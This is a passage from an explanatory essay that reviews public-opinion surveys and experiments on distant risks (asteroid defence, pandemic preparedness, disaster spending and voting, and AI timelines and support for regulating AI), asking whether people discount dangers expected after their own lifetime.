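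Respondents preferred an early launch even though an early mission is more likely to be wasted. Astronomers need time to work out an asteroid's path, and many asteroids that look dangerous at first turn out to be harmless. But an early mission can use a smaller spacecraft and leaves time for a second attempt. Respondents seem to have accepted Russell's point about asteroids, that a distant harm can require prompt work.

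The experiment did not test for a lifetime threshold, though, because it varied when the mission would launch, not whether the asteroid would arrive while the respondent was alive. An early launch improves the mission's chance of success (*q* in the formula) without improving anyone's chance of being alive for the impact.

The survey's only question about respondents' lifetimes asked how likely they thought an asteroid disaster was before they died. More than half chose an answer higher than "less than 1%", the most accurate option available. Many people who support asteroid defence may therefore not think the threat is remote, although the options were mostly large percentages, which may have raised their estimates.

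People who gave higher estimates of the chance of a disaster in their lifetime were also more supportive, by 0.08 points on the five-point scale for each step up the list, after adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics. This modest link is consistent with self-interest, but the estimates reflect beliefs about likelihood as well as timing. Someone who sees a 25% chance of a disaster in their lifetime probably thinks asteroid strikes are common, rather than that one is due unusually soon. Believing that space deserves more national attention was a much stronger predictor of support.

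Older people were slightly less supportive. The estimated support of a 70-year-old was about 0.12 points lower than that of a 30-year-old. As in the petrol price surveys, the cause could be either age or generation.

### Eight weeks with a date

For a short time in early 2025, astronomers were tracking an asteroid with a possible impact date. A telescope in Chile had found 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and early calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting the earth on 22 December 2032 (Borzych, 2025, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*). The odds usually fall as astronomers collect more observations, but this time they rose, passing 1% in late January and reaching 3.1% on 18 February. Two days later they were back below 1%, and further observations soon ruled out an impact in 2032.

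Most adults could expect to be alive in 2032, but their personal risk was still small. The asteroid was about 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city but not a continent. A rock about a third as wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, injuring more than 1,500 people and damaging over 7,200 buildings.

The scare did get politicians talking about funding for planetary defence. Jared Isaacman, then the nominee to lead NASA, wrote on social media four days before the peak that it seemed "disproportionately underfunded". According to The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025), Representative George Whitesides asked at a congressional hearing that May whether NASA should spend more on it. The hearing's chairman, Mike Haridopolos, cited the 2023 Pew survey as evidence of public support, but that survey was conducted before anyone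 knew of this asteroid.

An effect is harder to find in the budget. The White House proposed deep cuts to NASA's science programmes within months of the scare, but Congress has since resisted such cuts. Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, reports that Congress approved $24.4 billion for the agency for 2026, and that the Senate subcommittee proposed slightly more for 2027, compared with the $18.8 billion the administration requested. These totals cover all of NASA, so they can't show whether funding for asteroid defence increased.

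Even a jump in public support in February 2025 would have been hard to interpret. The asteroid gained a possible impact date, a rising impact probability and heavy news coverage all at once, then lost them together, and any of the three could have changed people's minds.

### A small bill and few opponents

Planetary defence costs very little. Melamed and colleagues put the 2023 budget request at $138 million, about 0.5% of NASA's budget and roughly 42 cents per American. The 60-year-old in the opening example was asked for $100 a year, about 240 times as much. Planetary defence still accounted for less than 1% of NASA's budget in 2024, according to The Space Review, whereas the programme to return astronauts to the Moon costs tens of billions of dollars.

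A top priority need not be expensive, so this may not be the large mismatch with what the public wants that it looks like. Telescopes cost less than Moon landings, and a person could rank asteroids first and still be satisfied with what NASA spends on them. This may be true of most respondents who wanted to keep funding at its present level.

Support for monitoring asteroids also differs little by party. In the Pew survey, 64% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans made it a top priority, compared with about 70% and 30% for monitoring the earth's climate. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* describes similar agreement in Congress, which has ordered NASA to search for dangerous asteroids since 1998. For 2023, NASA asked for only $40 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find them. Congress gave it $90 million, still well short of the $170 million the project needed. Building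 a telescope doesn't require anyone to drive less or close a factory, so few people have a reason to deny the danger.

A clear remedy might also increase support, since people are more willing to pay for prevention when they think it will work. In 2022, NASA's DART mission changed the orbit of a small, harmless asteroid by crashing into it. But this success can't explain the public's support, because 62% of Americans already considered asteroid monitoring a top priority in 2018. Five months after the test, only 28% of the people surveyed by Melamed and colleagues had heard of DART. Those who had were slightly more supportive, perhaps because people who like space are more likely to follow space news.

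Pew's question required no sacrifice, which probably matters more. Asteroid defence got strong support when people could approve it at no cost, but weak support when choosing it meant turning down money for another danger. The 60% figure is therefore good evidence that Americans approve of a cheap programme, but poor evidence of how much they would give up for it.

### No date is not a late date

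Support for asteroid defence also doesn't show that people will pay to prevent a disaster they know they won't live to see, because an asteroid with no expected date could come next year. If the yearly chance of a strike that kills a large part of humanity were, say, 1 in 1,000, a 45-year-old with 36.5 years left would have about a 3.6% chance of living to see one. Protection against that risk could easily be worth 42 cents a year to a purely selfish person.

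A test of the lifetime threshold would have to vary the date of the impact, and none of these surveys and experiments did. Asteroids would suit such a test unusually well because all the harm comes at once. Researchers could tell random groups that a large asteroid has the same chance of striking in 15, 40, 65 or 90 years. Each group would also read that a mission must launch within five years, has a 90% chance of success and will cost each household $100 a year. Because these details would be the same for everyone, a later impact would not give people a reason to wait or to expect failure. If support fell by far the most between 15 and 40 years among 60-year-olds, and between 40 and 65 years among 35-year-olds, the most likely explanation would be that the later date lay beyond their own lifetimes.

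## Pandemics and disasters: lifetime odds, budgets and votes

Pandemics, like asteroids, have no set date, but they come far more often. How much they threaten a person therefore depends on how likely one is within that person's lifetime. If a disaster has the same chance *p* of striking every year, whatever happened the year before, then

chance of at least one in *t* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for ten years is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90%. That leaves about a 10% chance of at least one disaster. Over fifty years, the chance rises to about 40%.

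| Chance each year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 50 years | Over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 64% | 98% |

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the 45-year-old from earlier sections has about a 31% chance of living to see one. The average wait is 100 years, and people often call such a disaster a once-in-a-century event, which makes it sound like a problem for later generations.

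A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 may be at least that likely. According to *Global health 2050*, a report on halving premature deaths by mid-century, there were at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between the great influenza of 1918 and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19. That leaves two pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 in just over a century, or a chance of about 2% a year. The chance is about 1% if we leave out 1918 because the count starts there. The 45-year-old's chance of living through another would then be between 31% and 52%, though two events are too few to give a reliable rate.

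### One car trip or a lifetime of driving

People may ignore risks like these because they think about them one year, or one car trip, at a time. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein calculated that about 1 in 3.5 million car trips killed someone in the car and 1 in 100,000 caused a disabling injury. But over 50 years and 40,000 trips, an American had about a 1% chance of dying in a crash and a one in three chance of a disabling injury.

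The researchers gave 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip odds or the lifetime odds. In the single-trip group, about 10% (4 of 41) thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, whereas 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more. A law requiring seat belts or air bags had the support of 54% of the single-trip group and 78% of the lifetime group. But the single-trip group also read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group that they were "quite important", which could account for the whole difference.

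Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, tried the idea in television and radio adverts where an announcer said that one in three drivers would be seriously injured during their lifetime. They divided 285 people into eight groups. Among those who got both the television and radio adverts, 31% reported wearing seat belts more often afterwards, compared with 6% of those who got no advert. In the four groups that got only one of these adverts, the figure was between 11% and 24%. But it was also 14% among people who saw an advert about drunk driving that never mentioned seat belts. Each group had only about 35 people, so the lifetime odds may have added little to a general reminder that roads are dangerous.

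Recent experiments on flood insurance are more convincing because the researchers changed only how they stated the odds. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes online experiments in which more people bought insurance when they read about the risk over a longer period. In one, 2,076 people each had an imaginary house with a 1% chance of flooding every year. Insurance was fairly priced, at 1% of the damage a flood would do. Half the participants read that the chance of a flood was 1% a year, and the other half read that it was 26% over 30 years.

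In the first round, about 62% of the first group bought insurance, and the share was 15 percentage points higher in the second group. The gap lasted through all 15 rounds, even though participants learned after each round whether a flood had occurred. The stakes were real for only about one participant in 100, chosen at random. In a similar experiment with people from flood-prone American counties, the first-round difference was only 6 points, perhaps because 72% of those who read the yearly odds already bought insurance.

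Participants read one of three descriptions of the same yearly flood risk: a 5% chance over five years, 26% over 30 years, or 87% over 200 years. All three groups bought insurance about equally often. If longer periods worked by making people think about their own lifetime, 200 years should have seemed irrelevant, and fewer people in that group should have bought insurance.

In another experiment, the researchers gave people the same percentage chance of a flood over different periods. A 63% chance implies a yearly risk of about 9.5% over 10 years, but only 0.5% over 200. Compared with a 1% chance over the same period, a 63% chance raised insurance purchases by 21 points over 200 years and by about twice as much over 10. People apparently took the period into account, but much less than the difference in yearly risk warranted.

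This makes the method easy to misuse. Chicago Booth notes that restating a 0.1% yearly flood risk as 1% over a decade may not be enough to change behaviour, and that insurers might quote 18% over 200 years. The 18% is correct, but a 45-year-old has only about a 3.6% chance of living to see such a flood. The experiments concern insurance that pays the buyer, so they don't show whether lifetime odds would increase support for a tax that protects everyone.

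### What people say they would pay to prevent a pandemic

Before COVID-19, many Europeans said they would pay for protection against pandemics. For *Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases*, Himmler, van Exel and colleagues (2020) asked 3,140 people aged 18 to 65 in six countries in early 2018 how much extra tax they would pay for an international system to detect and contain outbreaks. The median answer was €10 per household a month, and the mean was €21.80.

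Those averages exclude 306 people who offered nothing as a protest, usually because they thought the system was the government's responsibility, and 121 whose offers exceeded 5% of their household income. Counting the protesters as zeros would lower the mean to about €19.60. The yearly totals are less certain. Himmler and colleagues cite research showing that people offer similar amounts whether the payment is monthly or yearly, so someone who offered €10 a month might have offered about the same amount for a whole year.

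Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer (2021), in *Did the COVID-19 pandemic change the willingness to pay*, repeated the 2018 survey in March and April 2020, when most of the six countries were under strict restrictions. The mean amount people were willing to pay had risen by about 50% and the median by about 30%. The share who considered outbreaks a major public health concern had risen from 65% to 81%. But the mean in 2018, when a pandemic was still hypothetical, was already about two-thirds of the 2020 mean, so most of the willingness to pay did not depend on a pandemic being under way.

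Such figures can depend heavily on a few people's answers. PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network's *National Poll on American Attitudes Toward U.S. Government Investments in Pandemic Preparedness* (2023) reports how much 2,000 American adults, polled in January 2023, said they would voluntarily give each year for a reliable system to stop outbreaks. The two organisations, which campaign for preparedness, used the mean of $580 to conclude that Americans would contribute as much as $83.5 billion a year. But the median was $25, which would raise $3.6 billion, and about 36% of the counted answers were zero. The highest offer, $240,000, accounts for nearly a quarter of the mean.

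People also put a high value on preventing pandemic deaths when the cost falls on the whole economy. In surveys in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, Lancsar found that the public would give up about $5 million to $7 million to avoid one death, according to the Harvard Center for Health Decision Science's *Preparing for Future Pandemics*. Shulman and Thornley used a similar figure, $7 million a life, to value preventing catastrophes.

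Neither the European surveys nor the American poll compared a pandemic expected soon with one expected decades later, so they can't show how much the date matters. Older people offered less in the 2018 survey, but this is hard to interpret as self-interest because, although they are less likely to live to see a pandemic, they are generally more vulnerable to infectious diseases.

### Popular support without the money

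American spending on pandemic preparedness fell over the two decades before COVID-19, according to PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network. By early 2023, Congress had still not acted on recent proposals to increase it. As with asteroids, approval in a poll did not lead to a large budget. In the pandemic poll, 66% of respondents supported federal investment in preparedness, and 50% supported an increase of the size the Biden administration had requested.

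These people had just lived through a pandemic, so they already knew one could come in their lifetime. But 49% believed the country was better prepared than before COVID-19. Voters who think the government has dealt with a problem have little reason to press for more money, however much they care about it.

Direct experience of the disease did not reliably increase support either. People who knew someone who became seriously ill or died were more likely to support federal funding, but people who had been ill themselves were less likely to support it, after accounting for party, education and other experiences of the pandemic. Being a Democrat was a stronger predictor than any of these experiences.

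### What voters reward in real elections

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined whether American voters reward presidents for preventing disasters. It combined county results from the presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of natural disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief spending included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood defences and training for firefighters.

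Healy and Malhotra looked at how each county's vote changed as spending there changed. Simply comparing counties would be misleading, because a county that floods often might also happen to vote Republican. The researchers also allowed for national swings, the amount of damage and the governing party's previous vote share.

When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. The same increase in preparedness spending was associated with a loss of about 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.35. Voters might therefore have rewarded preparedness with 0.1 points, but not with anything close to the gain from relief.

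The federal government similarly spent far more on disaster relief than on preparedness, an average of $3.05 billion a year compared with $195 million between 1985 and 2004. Yet preparedness seems to have been a very good investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms, about $6.7 million, was associated with a reduction of about $49.4 million in damage in the next term. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single term. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of damage in total, after allowing for interest and for projects wearing out.

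The margin of error for the $7.37 estimate runs from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably prevent less damage. Still, the benefits came within about a decade of the spending, so the vast majority of voters could expect to live to see them. A lifetime threshold therefore can't explain why voters didn't reward the spending.

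Ordinary impatience doesn't easily explain it either. To prefer $1 now to $7.37 in four years, a voter would need a discount rate of about 65% a year, far above even the 16.8% that Cropper and colleagues found for lives saved in five years. But if the true benefit were only $1.60, a rate of about 12% would be enough.

Healy and Malhotra's other argument against short-sightedness is that voters responded to relief spending from the whole three years before an election about as strongly as to relief spending from the last year alone. But this shows only that voters remembered the relief. A very impatient voter could remember it and still care little about preventing a flood in the next term.

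### Prevention, or just public works?

Who receives the money may explain the results better than timing does. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but gave no detectable reward for relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, even though it also came soon after the disaster. Since only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, Healy and Malhotra couldn't establish whether voters would reward prevention that came as a personal payment, such as a grant to strengthen a roof.

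Political targeting of relief could also explain some of its apparent effect on votes. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra controlled for that earlier result, but if officials also sent money to places where the party was gaining support, relief would appear to win votes that the party would have won anyway.

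Voters may also not know what preparedness spending does. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that attributed opposition to a lack of information, or misconceptions about the advantages of preparedness over relief, rather than to a lack of experience with disasters. If so, voters who don't reward prevention in presidential elections might still support it if someone explained it to them.

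Voters sometimes support spending on prevention when it is on the ballot. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood defences, mostly for levees in the Central Valley. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not protect. The vote came a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and supporters mentioned Katrina in their ballot argument, so it is unclear whether the measure would have passed without such a recent disaster.

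### Invisible success, fading memory and low trust

Residents notice a relief cheque much more easily than a flood that a levee prevented. Although a bigger levee is more visible, they still can't see the damage it prevents, which could explain why even large preparedness projects won no extra votes.

Publicity might lead voters to reward spending on disaster preparedness. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. From 1996 to 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the government did not choose the communities at random.

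Memories of a disaster also fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, and some repairs had presumably been made by then, but insurance shows a similar pattern. After a US flood disaster, the share of local households with voluntary flood insurance rises by 7% the next year, but the increase disappears within five years, even though residents' chances of living to see another flood hardly change in that time.

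Distrust probably matters too. Differences in trust in public institutions helped explain why people in some European countries offered to pay more than others for the outbreak warning system. Fear that later governments will break their promises may reduce support for long-term reforms, but it explains the American election results less well, because voters did not reward even preparedness projects that the government started and finished within a single presidential term.

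Many people also fail to protect their own homes. Only about 17% of the residents hit hardest by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance. Some may have found it too expensive, and others may have expected the government to help them afterwards, which it did, with more than $1.2 billion in housing assistance.

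## Artificial intelligence: expected dates and support for regulation

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as matching people at most work. Nobody knows when advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, or whether it will, so these forecasts are the public's closest substitute for an expected date. If people neglect disasters they don't expect to live to see, those whose timelines extend beyond their own lifetimes would care less about preventing harm from AI, but few people seem to have timelines that long.

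### When the public expects powerful AI

In the summer of 2023, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues asked 1,099 American adults how many years it would take to create several kinds of AI, in one wave of their AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2024). Among those who didn't answer "never", the median guess was two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

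AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and "human-level AI" means roughly the same. The survey did not define either term, and the three-year gap between their expected dates suggests that many respondents were unsure what the terms meant.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It defined "expert-level AI" as systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" as systems far better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

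The poll's descriptions may have encouraged respondents to give early dates. According to the full report, Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that several companies were building expert-level AI and that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. Few respondents agreed with those researchers.

Americans gave early dates well before ChatGPT came out. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a 2018 survey in which the public put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2026, a much earlier date than experts gave. So recent progress can't be the only reason people expect powerful AI soon.

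Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* About 72% said that AI would never lead to computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as people. The paper's abstract says that respondents expected AGI in more than 20 years, but this doesn't match its figures. Among those who thought it would happen and gave a date, 46% expected it within ten years and only 19% in more than 20.

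Respondents put superintelligent machines beyond human control further off. About 66% said such machines would never exist. Another 11% (32% of the rest) expected them in more than 20 years, and many of those people could expect to live another 20 or 30 years. At least six times as many Swedes therefore thought uncontrollable superintelligence would never come as thought it would come after their death. Disbelief is a much more common reason to dismiss the danger than a date beyond one's lifetime.

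Much of the difference between the two countries probably comes from how the questions were worded. In the main AIMS survey of 2023, 10% of Americans said AI would never be sentient when asked how many years it would take, but 24% said no when asked whether AI could ever be sentient. Asking for a number of years encourages people to assume that the event will happen, whereas Swedish respondents first had to say whether it would. The Swedish question about jobs also set a demanding standard, since it covered plumbing and nursing as well as office work.

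### What experts expect

Experts' dates depend just as much on how the question is worded. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task, at lower cost, by 2047. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, which sounds like almost the same milestone, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later.

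These forecasts also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers gave a year before.

The newest forecasts come from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when they expected AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

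The public gave the latest date for a narrower milestone, when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The panel's median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. People may give early dates for "superhuman AI" because they have heard dramatic predictions about it, and later dates when they have to picture a specific task.

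| Who gave the forecast | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| American public, 2018 (GovAI) | High-level machine intelligence | 50% chance by 2026 |
| American public, 2023 (Anthis and colleagues) | Human-level AI | Median of 5 years, leaving out "never" |
| Swedish public, 2024 (Fors Connolly and colleagues) | AI that does every job as well as people | 72% say never, 13% within 10 years |
| American public, 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Superhuman AI | 49% expect it within 5 years |
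| AI researchers, 2023 (Fors Connolly and colleagues) | Machines better at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Fors Connolly and colleagues) | Every occupation automatable | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Better than 90% of professionals in non-physical work | Median of 2050 |

A 45-year-old in 2026 would be 69 in 2050 and probably still alive. The only date in the table that clearly falls after their death is 2116. But a catastrophe could come long after AI reaches any of these milestones, and none of the questions covered that delay.

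### How many people want to slow AI down

Most Americans tell pollsters they want strict limits on AI. In the summer 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans, and 71% supported government regulation to slow AI development. The Future of Life Institute reported that 73% of respondents in the 2025 poll supported slow, heavily regulated development. About 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, and only 5% thought companies should develop it as quickly as possible.

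These figures probably overstate how many people hold firm views, because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. When the 2023 survey asked about the pace of AI development without proposing a policy, 49% said it was too fast, but 71% supported regulation to slow it down. In the 2025 poll, 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development and even more of them supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

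But the wording doesn't fully explain the majority. When Anthis and colleagues asked about a proposed six-month pause, 69% supported it if the question gave the arguments for it, and 66% did if the question presented the critics' side.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same survey and provides another check. On a seven-point scale of agreement, support for slowing AI through regulation averaged 4.9. Agreement with the opposite statement, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", averaged 3.4. It would have averaged 3.1 if everyone had answered consistently, so the tendency to agree with everything was fairly small.

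None of these questions included a trade-off. As with asteroids, it is easy to approve of prevention when it requires no sacrifice, and a respondent who wants a pause might change their mind if it meant waiting longer for a cancer drug.

The 2023 survey also found that 48% of Americans agreed that AI was "likely to cause human extinction". The statement gave no date, so one person might have been thinking of 2030 and another of 2500. 57% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI, so at least 5% agreed with both statements. Many respondents had probably not thought much about either, though someone could consistently believe that people will control AI and use it to destroy themselves.

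People were more likely to think AI might harm others than themselves. In the main 2023 survey, 75% thought AI might harm future generations, 70% thought it might harm people in the United States, and 59% thought it might harm them personally. At least 16% therefore saw a danger to future generations but not to themselves. Because AI can only harm people personally while they are alive, a majority thought it might do some harm within their lifetime.

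### Do people who expect AI sooner want more regulation?

No one seems to have published an analysis of whether people who expect advanced AI sooner are more likely to support regulating it. Such an analysis could use the summer 2023 AIMS survey, in which the same people said when they expected AGI and whether they would ban it. Their answers are public.

Bullock and colleagues used that survey to predict support for regulation, but left expected dates out of their models. Perceived risk was the best predictor. A respondent who scored one standard deviation higher on it scored about half a standard deviation higher on support for slowing AI down, and slightly more than half a standard deviation higher on support for bans. The models adjusted for trust, age, income, politics and several other characteristics.

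The risk measure averaged answers about extinction and about harm to the respondent, Americans and future generations, so the result can't show whether people want regulation to protect themselves or others. People who dislike AI for other reasons may also call it dangerous, in which case the perceived danger would not be the cause of their support for regulation.

Support for regulation was lower among people who trusted AI companies or AI itself, and higher among those who trusted the government to regulate AI. The  second finding fits the idea that people are less likely to support a policy when they doubt it will work (*q* in the formula), but it appeared only when Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar levels of trust in companies and AI.

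Older people were more supportive of both slowing AI down and banning advanced systems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in countries including Brazil, China, Germany, India and the United States, also found that support for regulation rose with age. In the Future of Life Institute poll, people aged 55 or over made up 45% of those who wanted superhuman AI halted until proven safe, or never built, compared with about 39% of American adults.

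This is the reverse of the pattern for petrol prices and climate policy, where older people were less willing to pay. It is still consistent with self-interest, because most older people would live to see a danger that arrives within five years. Among Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, older people tended to expect it sooner, so they may have thought it would affect them.

Older people may also have less to lose from slower AI progress. A 25-year-old who uses AI every day and hopes to build a career with it would lose more from a pause than a retired person who has never tried it. Comparing age groups is therefore a poor way to test how the number of years people have left affects their support for AI regulation.

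Changes over time are also inconclusive. Between 2021 and 2023, Americans in the AIMS surveys came to expect sentient AI sooner, and support for banning its development rose from 58% to 62%. That rise was not statistically significant after Anthis and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. They had also reworded the question about dates, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

Support might reasonably not depend on dates at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that some investments, such as government expertise in testing AI systems and forums for international coordination, are worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Someone who agrees could move their expected date by 20 years and keep the same views on policy.

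### Telling people that AI will arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested directly whether the date matters. In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups each read that "transformative AI" would arrive and threaten jobs in a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth, a control group, read no date.

In the texts, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many occupations, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

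UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports in its abstract that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these three policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern than in the control group but no more support for the policies.

In its press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the University of California, Merced, where Menon works, first says that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs, but later says that those who read about imminent AI were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about distant AI. The abstract supports the second statement. The first probably refers to the small increase in concern among people who had read any forecast at all.

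With about 610 people in each group, chance could shift the difference between two date groups by about 0.11 standard deviations either way. The experiment would therefore probably have detected an effect as large as the 0.17 Gazmararian found when people thought about their children, but it could have missed a smaller one.

Experiments that made climate change seem nearer also mostly had null results, but an early date could make preventing climate change look hopeless. This is less of a problem for retraining, because a government can start paying for it within a year or two. A forecast of job losses in 2026 or 2030 makes retraining more urgent without making it pointless, so support for it should have risen if people respond to urgency.

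### Why the latest date caused the most worry

Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, the question was about losing a job within the next decade, and the 2060 forecast raised this worry more than the 2026 one did. This is odd, because 2060 was 36 years away.

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the 2026 forecast is right and that, if it is, they have a 50% chance of losing their job to AI within ten years. The forecast then gives them a 5% chance of losing their job that way. Now suppose they think the 2060 forecast has a 60% chance of being right and that, because change would come gradually, it implies only a 15% chance of losing their job within ten years. That works out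 at 9%. The later forecast is more worrying, even though it would be much less alarming if both were certain. (All these percentages are invented.)

American conservatives, who supported climate policy most after reading about New York in 2066, may have responded similarly, but Menon and Zhang did not test how believable their forecasts were. The result could also be due to chance. An increase that is significant in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ, and a study with three dates and several outcomes could plausibly produce one surprising result.

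### A forecast that few people adopted

According to the press release, reading the forecasts led participants to think automation might come somewhat sooner, but did not meaningfully change their views on the timing. The experiment therefore tests the effect of hearing an early forecast, which is what matters to a campaigner, and is much weaker evidence about the effect of believing one.

Suppose that believing in an earlier date makes someone 10 percentage points more likely to support retraining, but only one reader in five believes the forecast. Average support would then rise by 2 points. Menon and Zhang would probably have missed a rise that small, because chance alone can produce a gap of more than 5 points between groups of this size.

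Many people may also have learned nothing new from the two early dates. In 2023, Americans who expected human-level AI at all gave a median estimate of five years, or about 2028. For about half of them, even the 2030 forecast would have been later than their own.

### Retirement comes before death

The experiment was not designed to find a lifetime threshold. Someone aged 45 in 2024 has roughly an even chance of living to 2060, when they would be 81. Most younger participants could expect to be alive then.

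But retired people are no longer at risk of losing a job, and anyone over 31 in 2024 would be past 67 by 2060, so most participants would have retired by then. If worry depended mainly on personal exposure, the 2060 forecast should have affected it least. Instead it had the largest effect, which is some evidence that concern doesn't drop sharply once people are no longer at risk themselves. This evidence is weak because transformative AI in 2060 could follow decades of smaller job losses, and because the worry was about the next ten years.

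Losing a job is also different from dying in a catastrophe. Unemployed people can find other work or live on benefits, and some participants may have expected to gain from automation. People who are unconcerned by a forecast about legal clerks' jobs might therefore respond quite differently to a forecast about the end of civilisation.

Americans have also become much more familiar with AI since March 2024. By autumn 2025, 46% were using AI tools at least once a week, according to the Future of Life Institute. They might now find a prediction of human-level AI within two years more plausible, or they might have grown tired of such predictions. Anyone repeating the experiment would need new dates, since 2026 is almost over.

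### Other experiments on AI and jobs

Zhang had found something similar in three earlier experiments, reported in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. Those experiments took place before ChatGPT, so the 2024 result was not simply a reaction to the excitement about chatbots.

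Other information about automation has changed people's views on policy. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation. This affected the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which describing how AI could replace workers increased support for AI regulation, but only among people who knew more about technology.

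Golin and Rauh gave workers odds for their own occupation, which may explain why their results differ from Menon and Zhang's. A nurse who reads only that AI will transform work by 2030 still has to guess what that means for nurses. In the flood insurance experiments, too, people responded when researchers restated the risk to their own house. But Golin and Rauh asked about taxes and handouts, while Menon and Zhang asked about other policies, so the kind of information may not be the only reason for the different results.

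No published experiment appears to have varied the date of an AI catastrophe. Researchers can't credibly tell participants that AI will cause a disaster in exactly 2045 or 2095, as they could with an asteroid impact. Giving odds would be more believable. One group might read that experts see a 5% chance of a catastrophe, nearly all of it in the next 30 years, and another that experts see the same 5% chance, nearly all of it after 2100. The researchers would also need to ask participants afterwards when they expected the danger to come. Otherwise, a null result could again mean only that participants didn't believe what they had read.

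## What the evidence implies for communicating distant AI risk

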